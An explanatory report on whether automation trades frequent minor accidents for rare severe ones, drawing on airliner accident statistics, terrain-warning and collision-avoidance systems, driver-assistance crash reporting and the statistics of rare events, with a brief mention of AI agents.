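# Does automation trade frequent small failures for rare severe ones? The safety records of airliners, driver assistance and robotaxis, and what they imply for AI agents

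## What a tradeoff between frequency and severity would look like in accident data

Automation means that a machine does a task a person used to do. In transport, the task may be control, as when an autopilot holds an airliner at its altitude, or monitoring, as when a warning system detects high ground ahead and alerts the crew. Much of the safety case for automation rests on the share of accidents attributed to human error. *Flight-Deck Automation*, a 1980 NASA study of cockpit equipment by Wiener and Curry, reported that more than half of aircraft accidents were attributed to it. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock, cited a share above 90 percent for American road crashes.

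People have worried for almost as long as automation has existed that it removes small accidents and leaves or creates large ones. Earl Wiener, who observed airline crews for decades, made this one of his half-joking laws: "Digital devices tune out small errors while creating opportunities for large errors." Aviation Week's *Wiener’s Laws* (2013) reproduces it as number 19 in his list. Airliners, driver assistance and robotaxis now have accident records long enough or detailed enough to test the idea.

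People have begun to ask the same question about AI agents, language-model systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, because companies now give them work without having a person check each step. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has said that its best-aligned model also carried the most risk. That kind of claim needs the same kind of evidence as Wiener's law.

### Frequency, severity and expected harm

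Frequency is the number of accidents or failures per unit of exposure, such as per million flights, miles or tasks. Severity is how much harm one accident does. Conditional severity is the average harm among the accidents that do occur, or the share of them that end badly; trips without an accident do not enter into it. Expected harm is harm per unit of exposure, and it ties the other quantities together:

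expected harm = frequency × average severity

If a fleet has 10 accidents per million trips and each injures two people on average, its expected harm is 20 injuries per million trips. If the frequency halves and the average severity triples, expected harm rises to 30, but if severity rises by only half, expected harm falls to 15. A rise in severity therefore doesn't show whether expected harm rose unless we also know how far frequency fell.

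Published figures often mix frequency and severity. Kalra and Paddock divided the 32,719 deaths on American roads in 2013 by the nearly 3 trillion miles Americans drive in a year, and got 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They called this a failure rate, but it measures expected harm, since a crash that kills four people counts four times. A critic on Driverless Future, a blog about self-driving cars, objected that the numerator should be fatal crashes, and gave totals of 32,166 fatal crashes and 35,091 deaths. The critic is right about frequency, though on the road the two counts differ by only about 9 percent. In aviation, where one accident can kill several hundred people, the number of fatal accidents and the number of deaths can move in opposite directions from one year to the next.

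### Three claims that share one slogan

Wiener's law can mean that the remaining accidents are worse on average, that severe accidents become more common per flight or per mile, or that automation introduces new types of failure. These are separate claims, but people regularly cite evidence for one as evidence for another.

An analyst can test whether the remaining accidents are worse on average, without data on exposure, by comparing the share of accidents that had severe outcomes with the automation and without it. If the same rule decided which accidents were included in both groups, a larger share with the automation confirms the claim, and an equal or smaller share refutes it.

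Testing the claim that severe accidents become more common also requires the number of severe accidents per flight or mile in comparable conditions. A rise in that rate would support the claim, but automation may have done some harm even if the rate fell, because improvements in runways, training, brakes and hospitals over the same years could have hidden it. The ideal comparison is with what the rate would have been without the automation. Nobody can observe that directly, so the best practical substitute is to compare equipped and unequipped vehicles in the same period.

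Identifying new types of failure requires a different kind of evidence, investigations of individual accidents. Wiener and Curry described a clear case involving the Nord 262, a twin-propeller airliner. It had a device that sensed a loss of engine power on takeoff and turned the dead engine's propeller blades edge-on to the airflow. The device was meant to keep a hurried crew from shutting down the wrong engine. Shortly after one Nord 262 left Los Angeles, a broken hydraulic hose in the sensing mechanism triggered the device on a healthy right engine. The crew then shut down the left engine, which was also working, and the aircraft came down in the Pacific. People died in the accident. In another of their cases, a false stall warning at about 150 knots led a DC-9 crew at Denver to abandon a takeoff. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway, and some passengers had non-fatal injuries.

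Accidents like these, which happen only because the safety equipment was present, are an induced risk. One accident is enough to confirm that a new failure type exists, and almost any complex device will eventually produce one, so confirming this tells us little. The useful comparison is between the number of accidents the new type causes and the number the device prevents. In the same paper, Wiener and Curry report that accidents in which aircraft struck terrain fell dramatically after the United States required ground-proximity warnings in 1974, and they judged the equipment favourably on balance despite its frequent false alarms. Wiener got the balance about right in another of his laws, where he allowed that solving a problem usually creates one and hoped only that the new problem would be less critical than the old.

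Of the three claims, only the claim that severe accidents increase per unit of exposure describes a real tradeoff, in which more severe accidents are accepted in exchange for fewer mild ones. The other two can be true even when accidents of every severity become rarer.

### An invented example

Suppose a transport system has 100 accidents per million trips before automation: 90 minor, 9 serious and 1 catastrophic. Two possible versions of automation both cut minor accidents to 5 and serious ones to 4, but version A leaves catastrophic accidents at 1, while version B doubles them to 2. For computing averages, a minor accident counts as 1 unit of harm, a serious one as 10 and a catastrophic one as 100.

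| Per million trips | Before | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor accidents | 90 | 5 | 5 |
| Serious accidents | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| Catastrophic accidents | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| All accidents | 100 | 10 | 11 |
| Catastrophic share | 1% | 10% | 18% |
| Average severity | 2.8 | 14.5 | 22.3 |
| Expected harm | 280 | 145 | 245 |

In version A, average severity rises about fivefold and the catastrophic share rises tenfold, even though accidents have not become more frequent in any severity category. The average rises because most of the minor accidents are gone. Any measure that removes mostly minor accidents has this effect, whether or not it involves automation. Someone who looked only at the accidents would conclude that both versions had become more dangerous "when things go wrong". Only the catastrophic rate per million trips distinguishes them.

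Only version B is a real tradeoff, because version A causes less expected harm than the old system at any weighting. Whether version B is better than the old system depends on how much worse one judges a catastrophe to be than a minor accident. If a catastrophe counts as 100 units, version B reduces expected harm from 280 to 245. If it counts as 1,000 units, version B raises expected harm from 1,180 to 2,045. The two systems break even at 135 units, so anyone who thinks one catastrophe is worse than 135 minor accidents should prefer the old system.

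### Why the severe end is the hardest to measure

The catastrophe rate, which distinguishes version A from version B, takes the longest to measure. Suppose an observer watches one million trips. The fall in minor accidents from about 90 to about 5 will be unmistakable, but the observer may not be able to tell whether automation doubled the catastrophes. If the true catastrophe rate is 1 per million, chance alone will produce two or more about 26 percent of the time. If it is 2 per million, there is still a 41 percent chance of seeing one or none.

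Often the count is zero. After n trips with no event, the upper limit of the 95 percent confidence interval for the rate is about 3/n, a formula known as the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) offered it to fellow surgeons who were reporting zero deaths in their series of operations. They credited the formula to Hanley and restricted it to n above 30.

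If each trip carries an independent chance p of the event, the chance of n trips in a row without it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p compatible with a clean record at the 95 percent level is the one that makes this chance 5 percent. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

The number of trips needed to show that an event is rare grows in proportion to its rarity. In the invented example, about 33,000 trips without a minor accident would show that minor accidents are rarer than 90 per million trips. Showing that catastrophes are rarer than 1 per million takes 3 million trips without a catastrophe.

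Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet of self-driving cars must drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its death rate is no higher than the human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A hundred cars running day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. The rule of three gives about 4 million miles for reported injuries, which human drivers have at a rate of 77 per 100 million miles, and about 1.6 million miles for reported crashes, at a rate of 190. These distances are minimums because they assume no failures. If the fleet causes deaths at the human rate, estimating that rate to within 20 percent requires about 96 deaths, which would take some 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. A fleet with a lower death rate would have to drive even farther for an equally precise estimate.

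Google's fleet drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode from 2009 to 2015 and had 11 crashes and no deaths. By the rule of three, its death rate could still have been as high as about 230 per 100 million miles, more than 200 times the human rate, so we can't tell from the lack of deaths whether the fleet was very safe or very dangerous.

The rule gives only an upper bound on the risk, so a small sample can produce an alarming figure for an event that may never happen. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods in drug safety, includes the same warning about side effects that no trial participant suffered. The rule also assumes that the risk stays constant and that trips are independent. But a software update changes the system partway through the count, and one defect in a shared program can cause many accidents at once, so the true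 uncertainty for automated fleets is usually wider than 3/n.

### Levels of driving automation and the crash reports

For cars, both the exposure and the reporting rule depend on what kind of automation is driving. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the standards body SAE, sets out the usual scale, which runs from Level 0 to Level 5. A Level 2 system can steer, brake and accelerate, but the human driver must supervise it throughout and remains responsible for the driving. A Level 4 system does all the driving within stated conditions, with no human ready to take over, and anyone inside is a passenger. The levels describe features, not whole vehicles, so a car with a Level 2 feature is an ordinary car when the feature is off.

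The stated conditions, called the operating domain, are the roads, areas, speeds and weather in which the system is allowed to run. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* gives the examples of a feature for freeway traffic jams and one for a particular neighbourhood in good weather. A system that runs only on easy roads should have fewer accidents than the national average for human drivers, who also drive on icy roads at night. A fair comparison of accident frequency therefore has to use human driving in similar places and conditions.

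In the United States, the main public source of crash reports for both driver assistance and automated driving is the Standing General Order, first issued in 2021 by the road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since June 2025, requires named companies to report certain crashes if the system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. For Level 2 systems, companies must report crashes that involve a death, a trip to hospital, a deployed air bag, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a car. For automated driving (Levels 3 to 5), they must also report crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, and most crashes with property damage above $1,000.

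Because of this difference in thresholds, the share of severe crashes in Level 2 reports can't be compared with the share in robotaxi reports. The Level 2 rule leaves out most minor crashes, so its reports will contain a larger share of severe ones even if the two systems crash in exactly the same way. In the invented example, a rule that dropped minor accidents would raise the catastrophic share before automation from 1 percent to 10 percent, even though the accidents themselves hadn't changed. Human benchmarks have a similar flaw because many crashes go unreported. Kalra and Paddock put the human crash rate at 190 per 100 million miles based on reported crashes, and at 382 after allowing for unreported ones. Seven of Google's 11 crashes were too minor to warrant a report to the motor-vehicle authorities.

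The reports also lack a denominator. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that companies need not disclose how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles travel. The counts are therefore not rates and cannot by themselves show whether severe crashes have become more common. Level 2 counts are probably incomplete too. Most of these cars belong to private owners, so a manufacturer whose cars transmit little data may never learn that the system was on during a crash. Manufacturers with good telemetry learn of such crashes almost at once, which makes them appear worse in the table.

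The reports are most useful for spotting new types of failure, because each includes a narrative of the crash. But companies may ask NHTSA to withhold the narrative, the software version, and whether the car was inside its operating domain.

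## The long decline in fatal airline accidents

Jet airliners have had some form of automatic flight control since the 1950s, and each later design has automated more of the flying. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) covers large Western-built jets from 1959 to 2025. These jets made 998 million flights and had 2,219 accidents, of which 645 were fatal and killed 30,434 people on board. Boeing counts any event with a death, a serious injury or substantial damage as an accident, so a tail scraped on landing can qualify.

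Only 31 of the fatal accidents happened in the ten years to 2025. Boeing's regional counts and rates imply about 290 million flights in that decade. That gives about 0.11 fatal accidents per million flights, compared with an average of about 0.87 for 1959 to 2015. Boeing calculates that the fatal accident rate fell by 60 percent between the last two decades, and the rate of all accidents by 35 percent.

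Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT measured the risk to passengers in *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024) by dividing deaths by passenger boardings. MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* and the Flight Safety Foundation's *Steady Improvement* give their results:

| Period | Passenger deaths per boarding |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 |
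| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million |

The risk has roughly halved every decade, or fallen by about 7 percent a year. Barnett and Reig Torra include deliberate attacks, which Boeing leaves out, so the decline doesn't depend on excluding them.

### The 2025 figures and IATA's fatality risk

IATA, the airlines' trade association, also counts turboprops, which have more accidents per flight than jets. It recorded 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, or 1.32 per million, down from 1.42 in 2024. Eight were fatal, one more than the year before, and 394 people on board died, compared with 244 in 2024. Fatal accidents still became rarer over the longer term, from one per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025. IATA revises its definitions and flight counts, so its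 rates are comparable only within a single edition. For example, IATA (2025) first reported the 2024 accident rate as 1.13 per million.

IATA's other main measure, fatality risk, went the opposite way from the accident rate in 2025. It rose from 0.06 to 0.17 per million flights. IATA takes the share of people on board who died in each accident, adds up the shares, and divides by the number of flights:

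fatality risk = sum of the shares killed ÷ millions of flights

A crash that kills everyone on board adds 1 to the sum, whether that means 200 people or the three crew of a freighter. One that kills 20 people out of 100 adds 0.2. Barnett (2019) explains in *World Airline Safety* that a measure of safety should ignore how many people are on board, because a Boeing 737 that hits a mountain has the same implications for safety whether it is full and 150 people die or one-third full and 50 die.

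Multiplying the 2025 fatality risk by the number of flights gives the equivalent of about 6.6 crashes without survivors, compared with about 2.3 in 2024. According to IATA, Air India 171 and the collision of a regional jet with an army helicopter near Washington caused over 77 percent of the deaths on board. But these two crashes account for less than a third of the fatality risk, because each adds only about 1 to the total of 6.6. Without them, the risk would still have been about 0.12, twice that of 2024. Much of the rest came from crashes of small turboprops and a UPS freighter that lost an engine on takeoff at Louisville.

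One of the eight fatal accidents killed nobody on board, so in most of the other seven nearly everyone must have died. Accidents were therefore slightly rarer in 2025 than in 2024 and much more lethal, as Wiener's law would predict. But a single year is weak evidence, because fatality risk varies widely from year to year. IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026) puts it at 0.22 in 2021 and 0.03 in 2023.

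### Whether accidents became more severe as they became rarer

Boeing's totals allow comparison over much longer periods. They omit Air India 171 because investigators have not yet determined its cause. The last column adds it back.

| | 1959–2015 | 2016–2025 | 2016–2025 with Air India 171 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accidents | 1,913 | 306 | 307 |
| Fatal accidents | 614 | 31 | 32 |
| Share of accidents that were fatal | 32% | 10% | 10% |
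| Share in which the aircraft was a total loss | 50% | 26% | 27% |
| Deaths on board | 29,319 | 1,115 | 1,356 |
| Deaths per fatal accident | 48 | 36 | 42 |
| Deaths per accident | 15.3 | 3.6 | 4.4 |
| Deaths per million flights (approximate) | 41 | 4 | 5 |

On these figures, airliner accidents have not become worse on average as they have become rarer. The share of accidents that killed someone fell from about a third to a tenth. Of the accidents in which the aircraft was a total loss, about half were fatal before 2016, and 30 percent have been since. In February 2025, for example, a regional jet overturned while landing at Toronto and slid along the runway upside down, and nobody died.

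Some of the fall in the share of accidents that were fatal could come from poor records, if minor accidents in the 1960s never reached Boeing's files. Poor records are less likely to explain the fall over the last two decades. In that time the fatal accident rate fell 60 percent and the overall rate fell 35 percent, so the fatal share dropped by almost two-fifths, from about 16 percent to 10 percent.

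The average number of deaths per fatal accident is weaker evidence. There are so few fatal accidents that including Air India 171 raises the recent average from 36 to 42. The average also depends on the size of the aircraft and how many of the accidents involved freighters. For passenger flights alone, it fell from about 59 to a recent average of about 52, including Air India 171, but that change could easily be due to chance.

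IATA's figures show little change in severity over the shorter period they cover. Between 2012–2016 and 2021–2025, the accident rate fell from 1.97 to 1.27 per million flights and fatality risk fell from 0.21 to 0.12. Dividing fatality risk by the accident rate shows that the average accident killed about 11 percent of the people on board in the earlier period and about 9 percent in the later one. That small improvement may not be real, because IATA hasn't adjusted its damage limit for inflation since 2005. It counts damage as an accident if it costs more than 1 million dollars, or 10 percent of the aircraft's insured value if that is lower. As prices rise, less serious damage passes the dollar limit, which makes the average accident look milder.

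The most important question for a real tradeoff is whether very severe crashes have become more common per flight. None of these series sorts crashes by death toll, but Barnett and Reig Torra's figures can be used to check indirectly. A passenger's risk of dying fell from about 2.9 per million boardings in 1968–1977 to about 0.07 per million in 2018–2022. The risk of boarding a flight on which everyone dies can't exceed the overall risk of dying, so in the later period it was at most about 0.07 per million. For it to have risen since 1968–1977, crashes without survivors would have to account for less than 3 percent of deaths in that earlier period. That isn't credible for a decade in which a single DC-10 crash near Paris killed all 346 people on board.

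Both versions of automation in the invented example removed mostly minor accidents, but in the airline record fatal accidents fell faster than minor ones, so the average accident became less severe. The remaining deaths can still be concentrated in very few events. Of the 153 passengers who died between 2018 and 2022 in the two safer groups of countries in Barnett and Reig Torra's study, 123 were on one China Eastern flight.

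### Fly-by-wire aircraft compared with earlier generations

Automation may have caused the decline, had no effect on it or slowed it. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) offers evidence on this because it sorts jets into four generations by their cockpit equipment. The rates below are the latest ten-year averages for each generation.

| Generation | First service | Main cockpit equipment | Average ends | Fatal accidents per million flights |
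|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1952 | Dials and early autopilots | about 1981 | 2.45 |
| 2 | 1964 | Better autopilots and automatic throttle | about 2008 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 1980 | Electronic displays, flight management computers, terrain warnings | 2025 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 1988 | Fly-by-wire with flight-envelope protection | 2025 | 0.04 |

Only generations 3 and 4 flew in the same decade. The older averages come from years with different airports, air traffic control and training, so the fall from 2.45 to 0.04 can't be credited to cockpit equipment alone.

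In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's controls send signals to computers, which move the control surfaces on the wings and tail. Flight-envelope protection software limits commands that would stall the aircraft, bank it too steeply or fly it too fast. Its main purpose is to prevent loss of control in flight (LOC-I), in which an aircraft leaves its intended path and the crew fails to recover it. LOC-I has been the largest cause of fatal airliner accidents over the last 20 years.

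Airbus puts the ten-year rate of fatal accidents from loss of control in flight (LOC-I) at 0.34 per million flights for generation 2 and 0.06 for generation 3. Generation 4 had none in the last decade. If generation 4 made about half of the decade's roughly 290 million flights, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.02 per million, well below the generation 3 rate. Over each generation's whole service life, Airbus reports a LOC-I rate 91 percent lower for generation 4 than for generation 3. The difference is too large to be luck, and it appears in the type of accident that generation 4's equipment is meant to prevent.

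Airbus has a commercial interest in this comparison, since its aircraft made 79 percent of generation 4 flights in 2025. It does not adjust its rates for airline, country or aircraft age. It also leaves out Air India 171, a generation 4 Boeing 787, and places the 737 MAX in generation 3. Counting Air India 171 and the two fatal MAX crashes against generation 4 would narrow the gap in overall fatal accident rates from about 3.5 times to about 2 times. Leaving out accidents that killed only people on the ground would widen the gap, with rates of 0.13 and 0.02.

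Comparing direct competitors suggests a much smaller benefit from fly-by-wire. The Airbus A320 family has it, while the Boeing 737-600 to -900 series, which does similar work for similar airlines, has conventional controls. In Boeing's figures, both have lifetime rates of 0.16 to 0.17 total losses per million flights, and 0.07 to 0.08 for total losses with deaths, although the A320's record starts about ten years earlier, in a riskier period. Older generation 3 types did far worse, with 0.88 total losses per million flights for the 737-300 to -500 and 3.41 for the MD-11. Much of the gap between generations 3 and 4 probably comes from these older designs and the conditions in which they flew. Flight-envelope protection may have prevented many LOC-I accidents without making the A320 much safer overall than its rival.

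Protection could also explain only part of the long decline. Even if it were the only reason for the gap, its use on 59 percent of flights would have cut the fleet's fatal accident rate from 0.14 to about 0.08 per million. Generation 3 aircraft, which mostly lack it, already have a fatal accident rate about 17 times lower than that of the first jets.

### Engines, training and institutions

Generation 3 also brought automation, including the terrain warnings that helped cut controlled flight into terrain (CFIT), in which a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground. But much else changed over the same decades. Airbus credits regulation, training and safety culture as well as technology. Barnett suggests a mixture of extensive training, the work of the US aviation regulator and accident investigators, and equipment such as collision-avoidance systems. Neither has worked out how much each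 factor contributed.

More reliable engines left crews with fewer emergencies to handle. Only two of Boeing's 31 fatal accidents in 2016–2025 had engine failure as their principal category, but without the same count for the 1960s, we can't tell how many accidents better engines have prevented. Radar let controllers keep aircraft apart in cloud and at night, and weather radar let pilots steer around storms.

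Simulators let crews practise engine failures and stalls without risking an aircraft. Boeing's figures suggest that this helped, though they group training flights with test, ferry and demonstration flights. The group has had 122 accidents since 1959, 42 of them fatal, but only one in 2016–2025, which killed nobody. Airlines also began teaching crew resource management, which became standard in the 1980s and trains pilots to share work, speak up about problems and question a captain's decisions.

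Aviation also has an unusually thorough system for learning from failures. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, an international agreement, requires the country where an accident happens to investigate it and complete a final report within a year if possible. Confidential reporting covers errors that did not end in an accident. In the United States, NASA has collected such reports since 1976, and pilots who report their own mistakes get some protection from penalties. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), a partnership between the US government and industry, assigns each fatal accident to one main category and checks whether its safety measures are reducing accidents in that category. Some of those measures are cockpit equipment, so CAST's effect is hard to separate from automation's.

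Differences between countries suggest that operators and institutions matter a great deal. In 2018–2022, passengers in the least safe group of countries were 36.5 times as likely to die per boarding as those in the safest group. That gap is about ten times the one between Airbus's generations 3 and 4, although airlines almost everywhere can buy the same models. IATA reported 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025 for airlines that had passed its safety audit and 2.55 for the others. These comparisons also mix several causes, because poorer countries and unaudited airlines fly more turboprops, and well-run airlines are more likely to seek an audit. The evidence for automation is strongest where the equipment targets one type of accident, as with LOC-I. Nobody has a reliable figure for automation's share of the whole decline.

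IATA found final investigation reports for only 63 percent of the accidents from 2019 to 2023. The share was 78 percent in North America and 19 percent in Africa. As a result, the category with the most deaths in IATA's 2021–2025 data is "other end state", which it often uses when there isn't enough information to classify an accident.

### Amalberti's argument and Air India 171

René Amalberti, a French physician who studied human error in aviation, argued in *The paradoxes of almost totally safe transportation systems* (2001) that this kind of progress levels off at around 0.5 disasters per million units of exposure. When a system has many accidents, investigators find a broken part or a serious mistake, and fixing it prevents the next accident of the same kind. Once those causes are gone, he argued, the remaining accidents come from combinations of small events, none of which could cause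 a disaster alone. Each event looks harmless in an incident report, so more reports and rules do little to predict the next disaster, and new safety measures may even do harm.

The fatal accident rate has since fallen well below that level. Boeing puts it at about 0.11 per million flights for 2016–2025, and IATA puts it at about 0.18 for 2021–2025. Barnett, who has measured the risk several times, also rejects the idea that it can't fall below some minimum.

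The decline shows some signs of slowing. IATA's five-year average for fatality risk was 0.12 in both 2019 and 2025. If the risk had kept halving every decade, it would have fallen by about a third. But the latest average rests on the equivalent of only about 21 crashes without survivors, too few to distinguish a real slowdown from chance. The small number of crashes supports a weaker version of Amalberti's argument, that a very safe system has too few accidents to learn from. In a paper on Norwegian railways, Elvik similarly asked whether a lack of information eventually stops progress.

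The accidents of 2025 give less support to the idea that the remaining dangers are unforeseeable, and are better explained by failure to act on known risks. The fatal ones included a mid-air collision, an engine that separated from a wing, a freighter that ran off a runway and a turboprop that hit the ground short of the airport. All of these hazards have been known for decades. IATA adds that rigid obstacles near runways probably made some survivable accidents fatal, although global standards already address such obstacles.

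Air India 171 might turn out to be a better example for Amalberti. The Boeing 787 took off from Ahmedabad for London on 12 June 2025 and crashed within a minute, killing 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 on the ground. Hindustan Times' *Why did AI 171's fuel switches move to cutoff?* (2026) sets out the preliminary findings. About three seconds after liftoff, the two engine fuel switches moved to cutoff, one second apart. One pilot asked the other why he had cut off the fuel, and the other said he hadn't. Within 10 to 14 seconds the crew moved both switches back, and the engines began to restart, but the aircraft was too low to recover. The preliminary report did not determine why the switches moved.

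A possible warning came in 2018, when the US regulator advised airlines to check whether the locks on such switches had come loose. AVweb's *Air India Final Report Expected To Be Delayed* (2026) reports that Air India had not made the suggested inspections, because they weren't mandatory. If a loose lock caused the crash, the hazard had been identified through the reporting system, but the response was too weak. However, the Indian government told Parliament in July 2026 that investigators had found nothing abnormal in the locking mechanism, according to the news agency IANS's *Air India Crash* (2026).

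Hindustan Times' *AI 171 pilot 'intentionally shut fuel switches'* relayed an unconfirmed report in the Italian newspaper Corriere della Sera that investigators would blame the Air India 171 crash on an almost certainly intentional act by a pilot. The final report was still two to three weeks away in mid-November 2026, according to *Air India 171 final report due in 2-3 weeks, court told* (James, 2026). If it finds a deliberate act, the crash will probably stay out of Boeing's and Airbus's accident statistics permanently, because both exclude sabotage and similar acts.

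## Terrain warning and collision avoidance in airliners

Two warning systems in airliners each target a single type of accident. Terrain-warning equipment is meant to prevent controlled flight into terrain (CFIT), and the traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) tells pilots to climb or descend away from another aircraft. In most airliners the pilots fly the manoeuvre themselves. TCAS is unusual because engineers have estimated how many dangerous encounters it causes as well as how many it prevents.

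### Terrain warning before and after satellite positioning

A crew can fly into a hill after descending too early, misreading a chart or losing track of its position in cloud. The ground-proximity warning system of the 1970s relied on a radio altimeter, which measures height by timing radio waves reflected from the ground. A computer calculated how fast that height was shrinking, known as the closure rate, and sounded an alarm if the rate was too high for the remaining height. An aircraft 1,500 feet above the ground with a closure rate of 3,000 feet per minute has 30 seconds before impact. The computer also warned the crew if the aircraft lost height just after takeoff or flew low without its landing gear or flaps in position.

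A radio altimeter can't detect terrain ahead. When an aircraft flew over flat ground toward a steep mountain, its measured height barely changed until it was over the slope, so the alarm came too late. In December 1995 an American Airlines Boeing 757 strayed off course in the dark near Cali, Colombia, and hit a mountain about 12 seconds after its ground-proximity warning began. The crew had started to climb, but 159 of the 163 people on board died.

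The terrain awareness and warning system (TAWS), which reached airlines soon afterwards, also checks the terrain ahead. It matches the aircraft's position, usually from satellite navigation, to a stored database of terrain and runways. It then projects the flight path forward and checks whether the ground rises into a zone around that path, called the look-ahead envelope. A first alert typically comes about a minute before the predicted impact, and an order to pull up about half a minute before. The envelope shrinks near a runway in the database because otherwise every landing would set off the alarm. TAWS also keeps the older radio-altimeter warnings as a second layer.

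The United States required TAWS on new turbine-powered airliners from 2002 and on existing ones by 2005. The earlier ground-proximity warning equipment had already helped. By one widely quoted estimate, large passenger aircraft had about 3.5 fatal CFIT accidents a year before it was introduced and about 2 a year by the mid-1970s. American controllers began to get automatic low-altitude warnings on their radar around the same time, so the improvement that followed can't be attributed to the cockpit equipment alone.

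IATA recorded one controlled flight into terrain (CFIT) accident in 2025, or about 0.03 per million flights, even though there were far more flights than in the 1970s. One year is too short to establish a rate. In that accident, an Angara Airlines An-24, an old Soviet-designed turboprop, hit the ground about 15 kilometres short of its runway in Russia, killing 48 people. IATA's accident list doesn't record whether aircraft had working terrain warnings, so it can't be used to count the accidents that the warnings failed to prevent.

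In at least three crashes since 2010, the terrain warning equipment worked but the crew did not act on it in time. A Polish air force Tu-154 carrying President Lech Kaczyński crashed in fog near Smolensk in April 2010, killing all 96 people on board. The airport was missing from the TAWS database, so a warning would have sounded on any approach there, even a safe one. Three months later, an Airblue Airbus A321 flew into hills near Islamabad after repeated terrain warnings, killing 152 people. In May 2012, a Sukhoi Superjet on a demonstration flight hit Mount Salak in Indonesia, killing 45. Its first terrain warning came 38 seconds before impact, but the captain took it for a database fault and switched the function off. Indonesian investigators calculated that the crew could have cleared the mountain by pulling up within 24 seconds of that warning. Of the three flights, only Airblue's was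 an ordinary airline flight.

### How TCAS chooses a manoeuvre

Serious work on collision avoidance began after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. According to a booklet on TCAS by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, several designs from the late 1960s and early 1970s worked in staged encounters. But the FAA and the airlines rejected them because the designs would have produced so many unnecessary alarms in busy airspace that crews would have stopped believing them.

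TCAS detects other aircraft through their transponders, the radio devices that most aircraft already carried to answer air traffic control radar, so it did not require special equipment on every other aircraft. Piedmont Airlines tested a prototype for about 900 hours in 1982 with the displays hidden from the pilots. Crews could first see the advice and act on it in a second trial in 1987. By then a DC-9 and a light aircraft had collided over Cerritos, California, killing 82 people, and Congress made TCAS compulsory, with a deadline of the end of 1993 for airliners with more than 30 seats. A worldwide requirement followed in 2003.

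The equipment sends out radio interrogations, and transponders nearby reply with their altitude. From successive replies a computer tracks the distance to each aircraft and how fast that distance is closing. It then estimates the time left until the two aircraft are closest:

time to closest approach = distance ÷ closure rate

TCAS uses time instead of distance so that fast and slow encounters get similar warning. Two aircraft 7.5 nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots, for example, are 30 seconds from meeting. An aircraft that drifts in from the side at nearly the same speed could come very close without crossing a time threshold, so TCAS also alerts at a fixed minimum distance. To trigger an alert, the aircraft must also meet a vertical test, based on the time until they reach the same altitude or on the height between them, according to a separate FAA presentation.

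The first alert is a traffic advisory, which calls out "Traffic, traffic" and prompts the crew to look for the other aircraft. If the threat grows, a resolution advisory gives an instruction such as "Climb, climb". Between 20,000 and 42,000 feet, the thresholds are 48 seconds for a traffic advisory and 35 seconds for a resolution advisory. At a closure rate of 900 knots, those correspond to 12 and 8.75 nautical miles. The thresholds are shorter at lower altitudes, where aircraft fly closer together.

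To choose between a climb and a descent, the computer models both, assuming the pilot responds within five seconds and reaches a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute. It selects a manoeuvre in which the aircraft don't cross each other's altitude if this gives enough separation (300 to 700 feet, depending on altitude). If both aircraft have TCAS, their computers exchange messages through the transponders so that one crew is told to climb and the other to descend. This coordination makes the advice safe, but only if both crews follow it.

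### The risk ratio and the harm TCAS adds

A crew that climbs on a TCAS instruction can climb into danger. The other aircraft may be reporting the wrong altitude, or its pilot may make a move that cancels the manoeuvre. Safety studies therefore compare the number of near mid-air collisions with the system and without it:

risk ratio = (near mid-air collisions not prevented + near mid-air collisions induced) ÷ near mid-air collisions without TCAS

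A risk ratio of 1 means the system has no net benefit, and a ratio above 1 means it does net harm. Suppose 100 near mid-air collisions would have happened without TCAS. If TCAS fails to prevent 6 of them and causes 2 new ones, the risk ratio is 0.08.

The FAA booklet reports that TCAS induces some critical near mid-air collisions, but that the total with the system is less than a tenth of the total without it. The published summary doesn't separate the encounters TCAS induces from those it fails to prevent, but together they number fewer than 10 for every 100 that would occur without it. TCAS must therefore prevent more than ten encounters for each one it induces.

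The protection TCAS provides depends on the other aircraft's crew. Standards set by ICAO, the UN aviation agency, require its logic to cut expected collisions to no more than 18% of the original number when the other aircraft has no TCAS, and to no more than 4% when it has TCAS and its crew responds. If the other aircraft has TCAS but its crew does not respond, the limit is 32%. The standards therefore allow more collisions when the other crew does not respond to TCAS than when the other aircraft lacks it, probably because coordination commits each aircraft to a direction on the expectation that the other will go the opposite way.

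These numbers come from models, and real crews behave differently. Early studies predicted that 90 percent of resolution advisories would need an altitude change of less than 300 feet. In service, crews often climbed or descended much farther, which disrupted controllers' plans and led to a new version of the software, 7.0. The studies also count near misses instead of collisions. In the simulations in the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the US accident investigators' final report on the Washington collision, a near mid-air collision means two aircraft passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. About one in ten of those would be an actual collision.

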